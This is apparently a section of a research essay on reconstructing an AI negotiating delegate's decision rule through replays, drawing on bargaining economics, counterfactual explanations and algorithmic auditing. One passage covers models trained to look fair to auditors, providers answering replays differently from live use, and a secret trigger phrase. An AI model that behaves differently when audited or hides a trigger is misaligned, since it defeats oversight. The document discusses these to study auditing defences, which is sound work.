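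By this standard, the bicycle log shows that v is at least $80 and sets no upper bound. Replays can raise the lower bound. In the invented round 3 grid, the delegate accepted $90 in one replay out of 20. If every acceptance is rational, v is at least $90. But if the delegate sometimes accepts by mistake, one acceptance is very weak evidence, and the investigator has to decide how many are enough. Replays can also set an upper bound if the delegate walks away from some price, and a refusal in the last round counts as walking away.

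Freyberger and Larsen then added assumptions about how offers relate to values:

- *Monotonicity* means that a person who makes a higher first offer has a value at least as high. For sellers, the records contradicted this for all 36 products, because the lower bound came out above the upper bound. The likely reason is that listings differ in ways the researchers couldn't see, such as a cracked screen in a photograph. For buyers, the assumption only compares people who faced the same posted price, and the records never contradicted it.
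- *Independence* means, for buyers, that the buyer's value is unrelated to the seller's posted price. The bounds crossed for 42% of products, although the crossing was statistically significant for only 8%.
- *Stochastic monotonicity* means only that higher offers make higher values more likely. The records were consistent with this, but it hardly helped. The upper and lower bounds on the share of buyers with values below a given price were 42.8 percentage points apart on average under the weak assumption, and 41.8 points apart with this one added.

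The draft also examines how often bargaining fails when a deal was possible, meaning that the buyer valued the item more than the seller did. Its most popular mobile phone shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Negotiations over this phone ended in a deal 27.6% of the time.

| Assumption added to basic rationality | A deal was possible in at least | Bargaining failed, when a deal was possible, in at least |
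|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 0% |
| At a given posted price, a higher first offer from the buyer makes a possible deal more likely | 27.0% | 0% |
| If one pair could trade, so could any pair with the same posted price and a higher first offer from the buyer | 50.8% | 46% |
| Higher first offers mean higher values, for both buyers and sellers | 88.9% | 69% |

The two middle rows also assume monotonicity for buyers. The 27.0% is slightly below the sale rate because it is an estimate. Every row uses the same negotiations under different assumptions. Freyberger and Larsen preferred the third row because the assumption behind the fourth had already failed for sellers. Using that row, the published paper gives a lower bound of 37% on the failure rate for the median product.

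An investigator who can replay the delegate avoids the cracked-screen problem, because the bicycle and the earlier messages are identical in every replay. But the stronger assumptions require comparing many buyers with different values, and replays of one log involve only one buyer unless the investigator changes the user's instructions.

eBay sellers could also give the platform a secret price at which it would accept offers automatically, and another below which it would decline them. These are close to written-down acceptance thresholds, and Freyberger and Larsen still treat them only as bounds. The automatic acceptance price is at least the seller's value, and the automatic decline price is at most the seller's value. They point out that a seller would do best to set both equal to the value if the buyer could make only a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. With more rounds to come, the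 seller has a reason to hold out. So if an investigator used replays to find a selling delegate's threshold exactly, it would be the same kind of evidence as an automatic acceptance price.

A buyer's reservation price also depends on outside options. Freyberger and Larsen define a buyer's value as the benefit of the item minus what the buyer expects to gain by looking elsewhere, and their method can't separate the two. If the bicycle is worth $150 to the user and an equally good one is available elsewhere for $115, the user would gain $35 by buying that one, so their reservation price is $115. If the delegate knew all this, a last-round replay could at best recover the $115, not the $150.

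### Reading a value from a menu

The investigator can get a tighter estimate by assuming that the delegate chooses its offers well. Larsen and Zhang (2018), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Identification and Estimation*, treat any move in a negotiation as a choice of two numbers, the probability P of getting the good and the expected payment T, counting no deal as a payment of zero. A buyer with value v gets an expected payoff of vP − T. Each available move gives a pair of P and T, and the buyer's choice among these pairs shows how much it will pay for a better chance of getting the good.

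The numbers below are invented. They show what might follow from three possible counter-offers by the bicycle delegate in round 3.

| Counter-offer | Probability of buying | Average price if it buys | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 0.70 | $78 | $54.60 |
| $75 | 0.80 | $80 | $64.00 |
| $80 | 0.86 | $83 | $71.38 |

Offering $75 instead of $70 raises the probability of buying by 0.10 and the expected payment by $9.40, which works out to $94 per additional bicycle. The delegate should therefore prefer $75 to $70 only if v is at least $94. Going from $75 to $80 would raise the probability by another 0.06 and the expected payment by another $7.38, or $123 per additional bicycle. If the delegate prefers $75 to $80, v should therefore be at most $123.

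The actual offer of $75 thus puts v between $94 and $123. This is much more informative than knowing that v is at least $80, and it includes an upper bound even though the delegate never walked away. If the menu contains every possible offer and changes smoothly, the two bounds meet at v, which equals the slope of T against P at the chosen offer.

Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, applied the method to 131,443 attempts to sell used cars at American wholesale auctions. Each seller, such as a bank or a rental company, sets a secret reserve price before the auction. If the bidding ends below it, the seller and the highest bidder can bargain. The secret reserve price is usually higher than the seller's reservation price. In the negotiations that ended with the seller's first response to a bid below the reserve, the seller accepted the bid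 74% of the time.

To estimate a seller's value, Larsen and Zhang worked out how the probability of keeping the car and the expected payment vary with the reserve price, then took the slope at the reserve the seller chose. The method works only if some negotiations fail, and about 30% of the attempts to sell a car ended without a sale. If every negotiation ended in a deal, the probability would never vary and there would be no slope to measure.

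Larsen and Zhang saw only the reserve price each seller chose, so they had to assemble the menu from many sellers' results. They caution that the menu of moves open to a trader may not match the one in the data. With replay, an investigator can trace one delegate's menu directly by replacing the delegate's $75 with $70, $72 or $80, running each version to the end many times, and recording how often the delegate buys and what it pays.

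If the original seller was a person, these runs need a simulated seller, and the resulting menu may be quite different from the one the delegate faced.

Precision also requires many replays. With 1,000 replays of an offer, the standard error of a probability of 0.80 is about 0.013, which is small enough to distinguish 0.80 from 0.70. In the table, though, a one-dollar change in the offer moves the probability by only about 0.02. Measuring that difference to within a tenth of its size would take tens of thousands of replays of each offer.

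The method depends on the delegate optimising, however many replays the investigator runs. Larsen and Zhang assume that traders are risk-neutral and choose the best available move given how the others actually behave. That is plausible for a company selling thousands of cars. A delegate dealing once with a stranger over a bicycle may be badly wrong about the seller, and then the menu it thought it was choosing from isn't the one the investigator has traced. The delegate may also not be weighing probabilities against payments at all. If it offered $75 because the number looked reasonable, the calculation would still return $94 to $123, but the investigator would learn nothing about its reservation price from that range.

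The menu does allow a partial check. Suppose the replays showed that offering $75 led to a purchase only 72% of the time, still at an average price of $80. For $75 to be the best offer, v would have to be at least $150 when compared with offering $70, and at most about $98 when compared with offering $80. No value satisfies both, so no optimising buyer with correct beliefs would have offered $75. Failing this test rules out the method for that delegate, but passing it is weaker evidence because a delegate could land on a sensible offer by accident.

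### What the offers show about concession strategy

The delegate's own offers are a second source of evidence. Researchers who build negotiating programs use the term *opponent modelling* for learning the other side's preferences or strategy from its behaviour. According to Baarslag and colleagues, a common approach is to assume that the opponent's offers follow a known formula and to estimate the unknown numbers in it by non-linear regression. This method adjusts an initial guess until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the observed offers.

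The best-known formula of this kind comes from Peyman Faratin and colleagues. Baarslag and colleagues state it in terms of utility. For a buyer's price offers, it can be written as

offer(t) = p₀ + (R − p₀)t^(1/e),

where p₀ is the opening offer, R is the reservation price, and t is the share of the available time that has passed, from 0 to 1. The exponent sets the concession strategy. If e is below 1, the buyer holds firm and concedes near the deadline, which negotiation researchers call a Boulware strategy. If e is well above 1, the buyer concedes early. Under any value of e, the offer reaches R at the deadline.

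The bicycle delegate offered $60, $68 and $75, so its total concession was $8 after one step and $15 after two. The formula fits if 2^(1/e) = 15/8, which gives e ≈ 1.10. This is close to a steady concession, slightly faster at the beginning. With N rounds in total, the implied reservation price is

R = 60 + 8(N − 1)^0.907.

R is about $88 if the delegate is planning for five rounds and about $113 if it is planning for nine. Both versions fit the three offers exactly and predict the same next two offers, about $81.70 and then about $88.10. The second of these is the five-round delegate's final price, but the nine-round delegate still has $25 to concede.

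An investigator therefore can't distinguish the two hypotheses by collecting more offers from before the deadline. In Bayesian learning, the investigator gives each hypothesis a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence. Both hypotheses predict these offers equally well, so the probabilities don't change. An investigator who starts out 70% confident in the five-round version will still be 70% confident after a thousand replays of rounds 1 to 4 that record only counter-offers.

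The log gives the instructed deadline of five rounds, but the resulting estimate of $88 is $12 below the instructed limit. The delegate may have kept a margin below its limit, or it may have planned for about seven rounds, which would give $101. It may also follow a different formula. If each raise is instead 7/8 of the one before, the same three offers fit a series that approaches $124. So even with the deadline known, the estimate depends heavily on the chosen formula.

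Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, argue that a single exponent can't describe a negotiator who holds firm at first, then concedes quickly, then holds firm again. They replace the power law with an S-shaped curve,

y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c),

where x is the turn number and y is the offer. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the curve levels off at d − b and d + b. Shah and colleagues intend these limits to match the negotiators' reservation prices. The number d is the centre of the curve, a sets how quickly the offers change, and c sets when they change fastest.

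This curve can describe more concession strategies, but its flexibility makes the reservation price harder to determine. It has four unknown numbers, and the bicycle log contains only three offers. One curve that levels off at $85 passes exactly through $60, $68 and $75, and so does another that levels off at $95. Replays could help a little, since the two curves' next offers differ by about a dollar and an investigator could average many round 4 counter-offers. But curves with closer limits would differ by less, and the delegate may not follow an S-shaped curve.

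Shah and colleagues fitted the curve to negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer's private valuation was $235,000 and the seller's was $225,000. They compared records of human negotiators with four small OpenAI models, each playing both sides of 100 negotiations. The median human deal was $230,000, and the human curves were centred close to that price. For all four models, the buyer's curve was centred at $225,000, $10,000 below the buyer's valuation.

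Shah and colleagues don't report how close the fitted limits came to the true reservation prices, so the study doesn't show that the S-curve can recover them. The negotiations averaged only five or six turns, which leaves few offers for fitting a curve with four parameters. The low centres may also partly reflect the instructions. In further experiments on bargaining power, the buyer's prompt named $225,000 as a target price, and a model that bargains around that figure is roughly following its prompt.

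Those further experiments bear more directly on the formula v − δV. Shah and colleagues varied each side's alternatives and time pressure while keeping the valuations fixed. A buyer with good alternatives and plenty of time should hold out for a better price than one with poor alternatives and little time. The models mostly ignored these differences or responded inconsistently. If a delegate doesn't adjust its offers to its alternatives or time pressure, an investigator can't infer v from those offers by assuming that it does. These were small models from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

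### Inference when the true price is known

These methods are hard to judge on real negotiations because nobody knows the true reservation price. TERMS-Bench, the benchmark with the handwritten counterparty, avoids this problem. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the counterparty a reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The model negotiating against it can't see these, but the researchers can, so they can score the model's beliefs about them.

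The counterparty's acceptance formula has the same ambiguity as the bicycle threshold. It never accepts a price worse than its reservation price. Within that limit, its probability of accepting depends on a weighted sum of how good the price is, how urgent the deal is, how much time remains and how the other side has been conceding. A buyer with a high reservation price and little urgency can therefore accept a given offer as often as a buyer with a lower reservation price and more urgency.

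The last-round method would work on this counterparty. In the final round, the term for remaining time falls to zero. Leaving aside the terms for past concessions, the counterparty then accepts an offer exactly at its reservation price at least half the time, and it never accepts anything worse. An investigator who replayed that round over a range of prices would see acceptances stop abruptly at the reservation price. The method works here because the researchers coded a hard limit, but a language model's acceptance rate may fall gradually instead.

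Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each. After each round, the model reported what it believed about the counterparty's reservation price, urgency and stance. All the frontier models saw more of the counterparty's behaviour over ten rounds, but the combined error in their beliefs stayed flat or grew. Most of the error came from misjudging the stance, and the combined score can't show how well the models would have done on the reservation price alone.

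In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave models the best possible inference from the counterparty's behaviour, calculated by a program that knew all the formulas. For Grok 4.20, this closed 18% of the gap between its usual earnings and those of an optimal strategy. Telling it the counterparty's true reservation price, urgency and stance closed the other 82%. The inference may have helped so little partly because the model made poor use of the probabilities it received. But the result also fits the view from bargaining economics, since even a perfect observer was left with uncertainty. That observer saw only one run of each negotiation, though, and replays from the same point would have provided more evidence.

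The menu method assumes that models optimise, and the benchmark also directly measures how far they fall short. When a deal was possible, the best of the 13 models earned about 77% of what the optimal strategy would have earned, and the weakest earned 22%. An investigator who applied the menu method to any of these models could easily mistake a bargaining error for a higher or lower reservation price.

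## Counterfactual explanations in algorithmic auditing, and how replay differs

A counterfactual explanation may be enough for some readers of the bicycle log, without the delegate's decision rule or reservation price. A user who thinks the delegate was too stubborn wants to know what would have made it accept in round 3. A regulator may want to know whether it would have accepted $90 from a seller with a different name.

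### The smallest change that flips a decision

Counterfactual explanations come from disputes over automated decisions about people, such as refused loans. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant whom a lender turned down at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted at £45,000. Each of their explanations has the form that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal explanation makes the smallest change that produces a different outcome. Philosophers who study "what if" statements call the resulting situation the closest possible world.

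Counterfactual explanations have a partly legal purpose. Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains no binding right to an explanation of a model's inner workings, and that most people could do little with one. A counterfactual can still help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without the company revealing its model. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly in a 2025 case about an Austrian credit agency. It said that telling people how far a variation in their data would have changed the result could be appropriate, and that merely handing over an algorithm would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. A refused price for a bicycle is probably too minor for these rules, but a delegate that negotiates someone's rent or salary might come closer.

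To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and search for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, x′ is the new input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the desired output, and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the original input. In practice, they solve for x′ repeatedly, raising the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target.

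For the refusal of $90 in round 3, f is the acceptance probability from the curve fitted earlier, the target is one half, and distance is measured in dollars. The delegate accepts $90 about 4% of the time. With λ = 10, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best x′ is still $90. With λ = 100 it is about $81.70, and with λ = 1,000 about $81.10. As λ grows, the best x′ approaches $81. So if only the price may change, the counterfactual explanation of a refusal is the acceptance threshold.

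The user also chooses the target probability of acceptance. With a target of 0.5, the statement "had the seller asked $81, the delegate would have accepted" is true in only half of replays. A statement that holds in 90% of replays requires a target of 0.9, which lowers the price to about $75.

### Which change is nearest?

The seller's message can change as well as the price. As the last section showed, a delegate that assigns a 50% chance to $90 really being the final offer has a threshold of $90.50, so it accepts $90 slightly more than half the time. The seller could therefore have reversed the refusal either by asking $81 or by calling $90 final.

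Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, then adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the median distance between the feature's values in a dataset and their median. A change therefore counts for less if the feature varies a lot. Adding absolute changes also favours explanations that change only a few features, which are easier to read.

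The seller's four prices in the log have a median of $94, and they lie $16, $4, $4 and $14 away from it. The median of those distances is $9, so cutting the price from $90 to $81 counts as a change of exactly 1. Whether a message calls the offer final is a yes-or-no feature. If most messages don't, the feature's median deviation is zero, and the investigator has to make up a number to avoid dividing by zero.

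| How the investigator measures distance | Ask $81 | Call $90 final | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 1 | 1 | both |
| Dollars off the price | 9 | 0 | "final" |
| Price change divided by $9 (from this log), message change set at 1 | 1 | 1 | both |
| Price change divided by $30 (from a wider set of listings), message change set at 1 | 0.3 | 1 | $81 |

If distance is instead measured by the number of changed characters, $80 is nearer to $90 than $81 is, because turning "90" into "80" replaces one character and turning it into "81" replaces two.

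This problem also occurs with numerical data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades. One student, with a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3, had a below-average prediction. The researchers asked what would have raised it to average. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, which is far off the scale, and an exam score of 20.6. With their weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

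In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object that scaling features by their spread in the data is arbitrary for the person who has to act on the advice. A year in a job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could advise the same applicant differently. Barocas et al. think it more sensible to measure how much money, time or effort a change would take. But that amount varies from person to person, and the lender rarely knows it.

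It also depends on who is asking. The bicycle seller can lower the price or call it final. The user could only have written different instructions, such as an earlier deadline. Choosing the change that takes the seller the least effort leads to the odd advice to bluff, because calling $90 final takes no effort whether or not it is true. Barocas and colleagues describe such gaming as changing a feature without taking the action that the decision maker had in mind.

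Another hidden assumption is that one feature can change while the rest stay fixed. A new job may raise an applicant's income but resets the length of employment, so someone who follows the advice to earn more may still not get the loan. The price in round 3 is also tied to the rest of the log. If it is changed from $90 to $81, the seller has come down from $98 by $17 instead of $8, and the delegate may treat this as a sign of further concessions. Any edit to the round 3 price must change either the seller's previous price or the size of the concession.

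This freedom gives power to whoever writes the explanation. If a lower price and a different seller's name would each have reversed the refusal, the company that runs the delegate can report the price and leave out the name. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations that focus on easy changes may conceal that a decision depended on something like race. At a minimum, they want companies to disclose how they generate their explanations.

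### Reporting all the nearest changes

One remedy is to stop choosing among equally near changes. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define an explanation that joins all the nearest changes with "or", measuring distance by the number of features changed.

Suppose a coded delegate faces a seller who asks either $90 or $81. It accepts $81, and it accepts $90 if the seller is calling an offer final for the first time. (The worked example of Ignatiev and colleagues has the same logical form.) In round 3 the seller asked $90 and had not called any offer final. The full explanation is that the delegate would have accepted if the seller had asked $81 or called the offer final. Because the explanation lists both changes, the company can no longer pick the one it prefers, although the list still depends on counting every change as equal.

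The list can be very long. Ignatiev and colleagues computed it for 3,755 predictions by models that combine many decision trees. The computation hit a five-minute limit in 428 cases. In the rest, the number of nearest changes ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19.

They therefore also propose an explanation that takes less computation. It gives one change at a time, together with the features that have to stay as they were. For the coded delegate, one explanation is that calling the offer final leads to acceptance at either price, as long as the seller hasn't called an earlier offer final. Another is that asking $81 leads to acceptance whatever the seller says. This kind of explanation partly answers the complaint about the job change, since the applicant would learn that the length of employment has to stay fixed. It needs no distance measure, and the computation finished in all 3,755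 cases, taking a median of half a second. Half of these explanations changed only one feature. The method of Wachter and colleagues, run on the same models, changed a median of 16 and failed to find a valid answer in 8% of cases.

Both kinds of explanation rely on a solver, as did the cross-examination of the simulated cars. With a language-model delegate, an investigator can list only the input changes that changed its decision in the replays.

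### How replay differs

An investigator can use replay to find a counterfactual explanation, but replay also has other uses. A delegate differs from the systems these explanations were designed for.

| | Counterfactual explanation | Replay of a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One decision | A sequence of decisions, each affecting the next |
| What can change | A fixed list of features | Offers, instructions and free text |
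| Result | One flip | A curve of acceptance rates |
| System studied | Usually gives the same score every time | May answer differently each time |
| Main use | Advice to a person, or grounds for a complaint | Reconstructing the decision rule |

A loan refusal usually ends the matter, but the bicycle delegate kept negotiating after it refused $90 in round 3, and it bought at $80 in round 4. Telling the user that it would have accepted $81 in round 3 makes the refusal look like a narrowly missed deal, when it saved $10. To judge the refusal, the user has to know what the delegate could expect by waiting, which an explanation of one decision leaves out.

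The smallest change that flips a decision is less meaningful when the input is free text. Researchers have long known that changes too small for people to notice can flip an image classifier's output. Wachter and colleagues point out that these are counterfactuals too, and that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the range of real ones. They conclude that x′ has to be a possible world as well as a close one. A missing comma that flips a delegate's decision would satisfy the definition without being useful to the user, though a developer might want to know about it.

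A single flip also doesn't show how sharply the delegate's behaviour changes with price. Two delegates with a threshold of $81, one with the spread fitted earlier (s ≈ 2.9) and one with s = 10, have the same counterfactual explanation for refusing $90. But the first accepts $90 about 4% of the time and the second about 29%, so someone deciding whether a purchase at $90 was a fluke needs the full curve of acceptance rate against price.

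Chance can also create false explanations. Suppose the AI negotiator has a 4% chance of accepting at $90, however the seller's message is worded. An investigator who tries 20 rewordings, with one replay each, has a better than even chance of seeing at least one acceptance, and might report that wording as the reason. Any apparent flip therefore needs to be checked with repeated replays of the new wording, alongside control replays with the original message.

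The two methods also serve different people. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the suggested change gets the loan even if the lender has since updated its model. No one can make the bicycle seller such a promise, because the talks are over and the bicycle is sold. An investigator reconstructing the delegate's rule can study changes that no seller or user could make, such as removing the memory of round 1, because the investigator isn't advising anyone.

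Counterfactual explanations are most useful for showing that a forbidden factor mattered. If the delegate reliably accepts $90 after an edit that changes only the seller's name, the investigator can conclude that the name affected that decision without knowing the rest of the rule. In the law-school example, the explanations for black students included changing their race to white, which exposed the network's bias. The explanations for white students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues stress that leaving a feature unchanged is no evidence that it was irrelevant. They expect large statistical comparisons to be better at finding systematic bias.

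### When one counterfactual is enough

For one class of models, a single counterfactual can show whether changing a particular feature can ever change the model's decision. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who tries to determine this by sending inputs to a company, which returns each decision with an explanation.

Their strongest result is for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. Suppose a coded delegate accepts any price up to $31 plus half the price of a similar bicycle elsewhere. If the similar one costs $100, the delegate accepts up to $81, so it refuses a seller who wants $90. The auditor wants to know whether the exclamation marks in the seller's message also matter, and asks for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision.

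With ordinary straight-line distance, the answer is a price of $82.80, a price elsewhere of $103.60 and the same number of exclamation marks. On a graph of the two prices, the boundary between acceptance and refusal is a straight line, and the shortest route to it meets it at a right angle. The weights determine the direction of that route. The price fell by $7.20 and the price elsewhere rose by $3.60, so the first has twice the weight of the second. The number of exclamation marks didn't change, so its weight is zero. One query was enough to learn the whole classifier, and would be even with a thousand features, whereas an auditor who sees only decisions needs more queries as the number of features grows.

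The theorem assumes a straight boundary and straight-line distance, so it doesn't contradict the warning that an unchanged feature may still matter. If the company instead measures distance by adding up absolute differences, as Wachter and colleagues do, the nearest flip changes only the seller's price, from $90 to $81. The price elsewhere stays at $100 even though it affects the decision, so this explanation is easier for a person to read but less useful to the auditor.

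A language-model delegate meets almost none of the theorem's conditions. Its boundary between acceptance and refusal need not be straight, so the nearest flip in round 3 shows at most what matters near that point. For example, a delegate might ignore exclamation marks at $90 and respond to them at $82. Free text has no agreed coordinates for defining a right angle, and the delegate's decisions vary by chance. The single query also assumes that the company supplies the exact nearest flip, whereas an investigator with a log would have to search for it with many replays.

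The advantage already shrinks for decision trees, where the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree, but in experiments the average was much lower. For a 188-node tree that predicted income from census data, the auditor needed about 11 queries to find that gender mattered, compared with 248 with random testing.

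### When the provider controls the answers

We have assumed so far that the auditor receives honest answers. In practice, the company that runs the delegate may also run the replays, and it may have something to hide.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that favour one group but look fair to an auditor who uses counterfactuals. Many methods search for a counterfactual by starting from the person's data and taking small steps until no small step improves the objective. They may stop at a distant counterfactual even when a closer one exists. Slack and colleagues trained their models so that the search stopped far away for both groups, but found a much closer counterfactual after a small, secret adjustment to the favoured group's data. In one example, the adjustment changed a male applicant's age by half a year.

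They tested this on data about crime in American communities. With the method of Wachter and colleagues, the average distance to a better decision was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the favoured group, so an auditor would see no problem. After the adjustment, the favoured group's distance fell to 1.8. The model's accuracy barely changed. Starting the search from a randomly shifted point removed most of the advantage, although accuracy in that test fell to 75%.

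A grid of prices isn't vulnerable to this trick because it covers the whole range instead of searching step by step. But no grid can cover everything a seller might write. A provider could train a delegate to concede as soon as the seller uses a certain phrase, and an investigator who never tries the phrase would see nothing unusual.

Yadav and colleagues suggest a way to catch a provider whose decisions are honest but whose explanations are false. The auditor submits the supposed counterfactual to see whether it flips the decision, then tests points closer to the original. For example, if the provider claims that the delegate would have accepted nothing above $75 in round 3, the earlier grid refutes this, because the delegate accepted $78 in 15 of 20 replays. But if the provider answers every query from a substitute model, the auditor can't detect this from the answers alone.

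Research on "manipulation-proof" auditing therefore assumes limits on what the provider can do. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines a version in which the provider can replace its model after the audit, but the new model has to repeat every answer the auditor has already received. The auditor also knows what type of model the provider uses, and tries to choose queries that leave the provider little room to change the property under audit.

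That property is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Godinot and colleagues prove that if the provider's type of model can produce any pattern of answers at all, the largest change it can make after the audit is

2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

Querying 10% of each group still leaves room for a change of 1.8 out of a possible 2. No strategy for choosing inputs beats picking them at random, because the auditor can't infer anything about one answer from another. In experiments, the provider had little room for change with simple linear models on larger datasets, but often had a lot with flexible tree-based models.

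Language models are very flexible, and there are so many possible messages that any audit covers almost none of them. This is a worst case, since an honest provider's delegate will usually treat similar offers similarly, but an auditor who suspects the provider can't rely on that. The rule that the provider must give the same answer to the same offer is also weaker for a delegate, because an honest one may accept $81 today and refuse it tomorrow. The auditor would have to compare acceptance rates, which takes many replays.

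Another defence is to plant queries whose correct answers the auditor already knows, often called canaries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the chance of catching a provider that alters m of its n answers as

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k,

where k is the number of canaries and q is the chance that each is effectively part of the audit. If the provider alters 50 answers out of 1,000 and q is 1, 20 canaries catch it 64% of the time and 60 canaries 95% of the time.

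The recorded decisions in the bicycle log would make poor canaries, because the provider has the log and can recognise them. The provider can also tell a replay from a live negotiation and answer it differently. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists this among known ways to game an audit. The auditor could collect better canaries by posing as an ordinary seller and recording what the delegate does. It would be more secure for the provider to deposit the model version, prompts and code with a trusted third party before any dispute, and for the third party to run the replays. Yadav and colleagues suggest something similar for cases where the provider may be lying about its model.

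### What replays give away

The information that helps an auditor also helps someone who wants to copy the model. For example, the exclamation-mark query revealed that the seller's price has twice the weight of the price elsewhere. It also gave one point on the boundary, where the seller's price is $82.80 and the price elsewhere is $103.60. These two facts determine the whole rule, which puts the boundary where the seller's price equals $31 plus half the price elsewhere (82.80 = 31 + 103.60/2).

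Counterfactuals can also reveal how more complex models decide. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies of neural networks from their decisions and counterfactuals. With 250 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on about 90% or more of new cases, and with 1,000 queries on 93% to 98%. On one of the datasets, a copy trained on 8,059 decisions without counterfactuals agreed only 81% of the time. Counterfactuals help because each one adds a point on the other side of the decision boundary, usually close to it. Giving several for each decision reveals more about the model. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, one recent attack recovers decision trees and random forests exactly.

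In a negotiation, the counterparty has the most to gain from such an attack. The $100 limit appears in plain words in the log, so no sensible provider would show the log to the seller. But a provider might offer the seller a tool that hides the instructions and shows how other offers would have fared, perhaps to settle a complaint. By replaying round 3, the seller would learn that the delegate's threshold was about $81, only a dollar more than the bicycle sold for. Replaying round 5 could be far more useful, because if the delegate accepts any price within its limit at the deadline, the seller could find the $100 limit in about half a dozen replays and refuse to go lower next time.

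A counterparty can learn something about a delegate's rules even without such a tool. A dealer who sells to thousands of people who use the same delegate can vary its offers from one buyer to the next and treat each negotiation as a query. If the dealer discovers that the delegate always opens at 60% of the user's limit, it can infer from an opening offer of $60 that the limit is $100.

Limiting the number of queries offers only partial protection. Aïvodji and colleagues note that an attacker who needs few queries can send them all at once or spread them over several accounts, so they look like ordinary use. Restricting who can replay the delegate is safer. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Under a similar arrangement for replay,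 a neutral auditor could test whether the seller's name affected the refusal and tell the seller the answer, while keeping the acceptance rates private.

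## Asking the delegate, or writing its rule in code, instead of replaying

Finding the bicycle delegate's round 3 threshold in the earlier example took 140 replays. Two proposals would avoid most of that work. An investigator could ask the delegate what it would have accepted. Or a developer could put the prices and the acceptance rule in ordinary code, which anyone with access can read, and leave only the wording to the language model. An investigator can question a delegate after it has negotiated, but a developer has to choose code before the talks begin.

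### Asking what would have changed the decision

To ask about round 3, the investigator restores the log to just after the delegate refused $90 and adds a question about what price it would have accepted. The answer is a counterfactual explanation, but it comes from the delegate instead of from a search over inputs.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate such answers are. The researchers gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 three yes-or-no tasks: using a person's age and education to predict whether they earn more than $50,000, a house's size and layout to predict whether it costs more than $1.5 million, and four medical facts to predict whether a patient has heart disease. No task had more than 1,936 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect each model's prediction for every input and see exactly where the predictions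 changed.

For each input, they then asked the model for a change that would have reversed its prediction. An answer was *valid* if the model reversed its prediction when given the changed input in a new conversation. They measured *minimality* by excess distance, which is the distance from the original input to the model's suggestion minus the distance to the nearest input that would have reversed the prediction. An excess distance of 1 would span the whole dataset.

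| | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers on the income task, average of all models | 97% | 36% |
| Excess distance of o3's valid answers (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Answers that found a nearest working change, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When the models could make any change, they made changes so large that they could hardly fail. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one it would price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the models had to make the smallest change, they usually changed too little to flip their prediction. The equivalent answers from the bicycle delegate would be "I would have accepted $40", which is true but useless, and the more precise "I would have accepted $88", which is wrong because, on the curve fitted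 earlier, it accepts $88 only about 8% of the time.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. They ruled out unstable predictions, because 91% of one model's failed answers on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. They also ruled out poor arithmetic, at least for o3, which picked the nearest of four inputs correctly in all 1,000 trials. In the 30 DeepSeek-R1 70B reasoning records they read, the model never tried to predict its own behaviour and often wrote as if some other model were making the predictions. Instructing it to predict its own behaviour step by step raised its share of valid answers on the house task only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and those answers were slightly further from minimal.

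Larger models may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models edit short texts to reverse their own classifications. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When a model first identified the reasons for its decision, its edits were smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but they reversed the decision less often. Asking the delegate to explain itself carefully could therefore produce a more convincing but less accurate answer.

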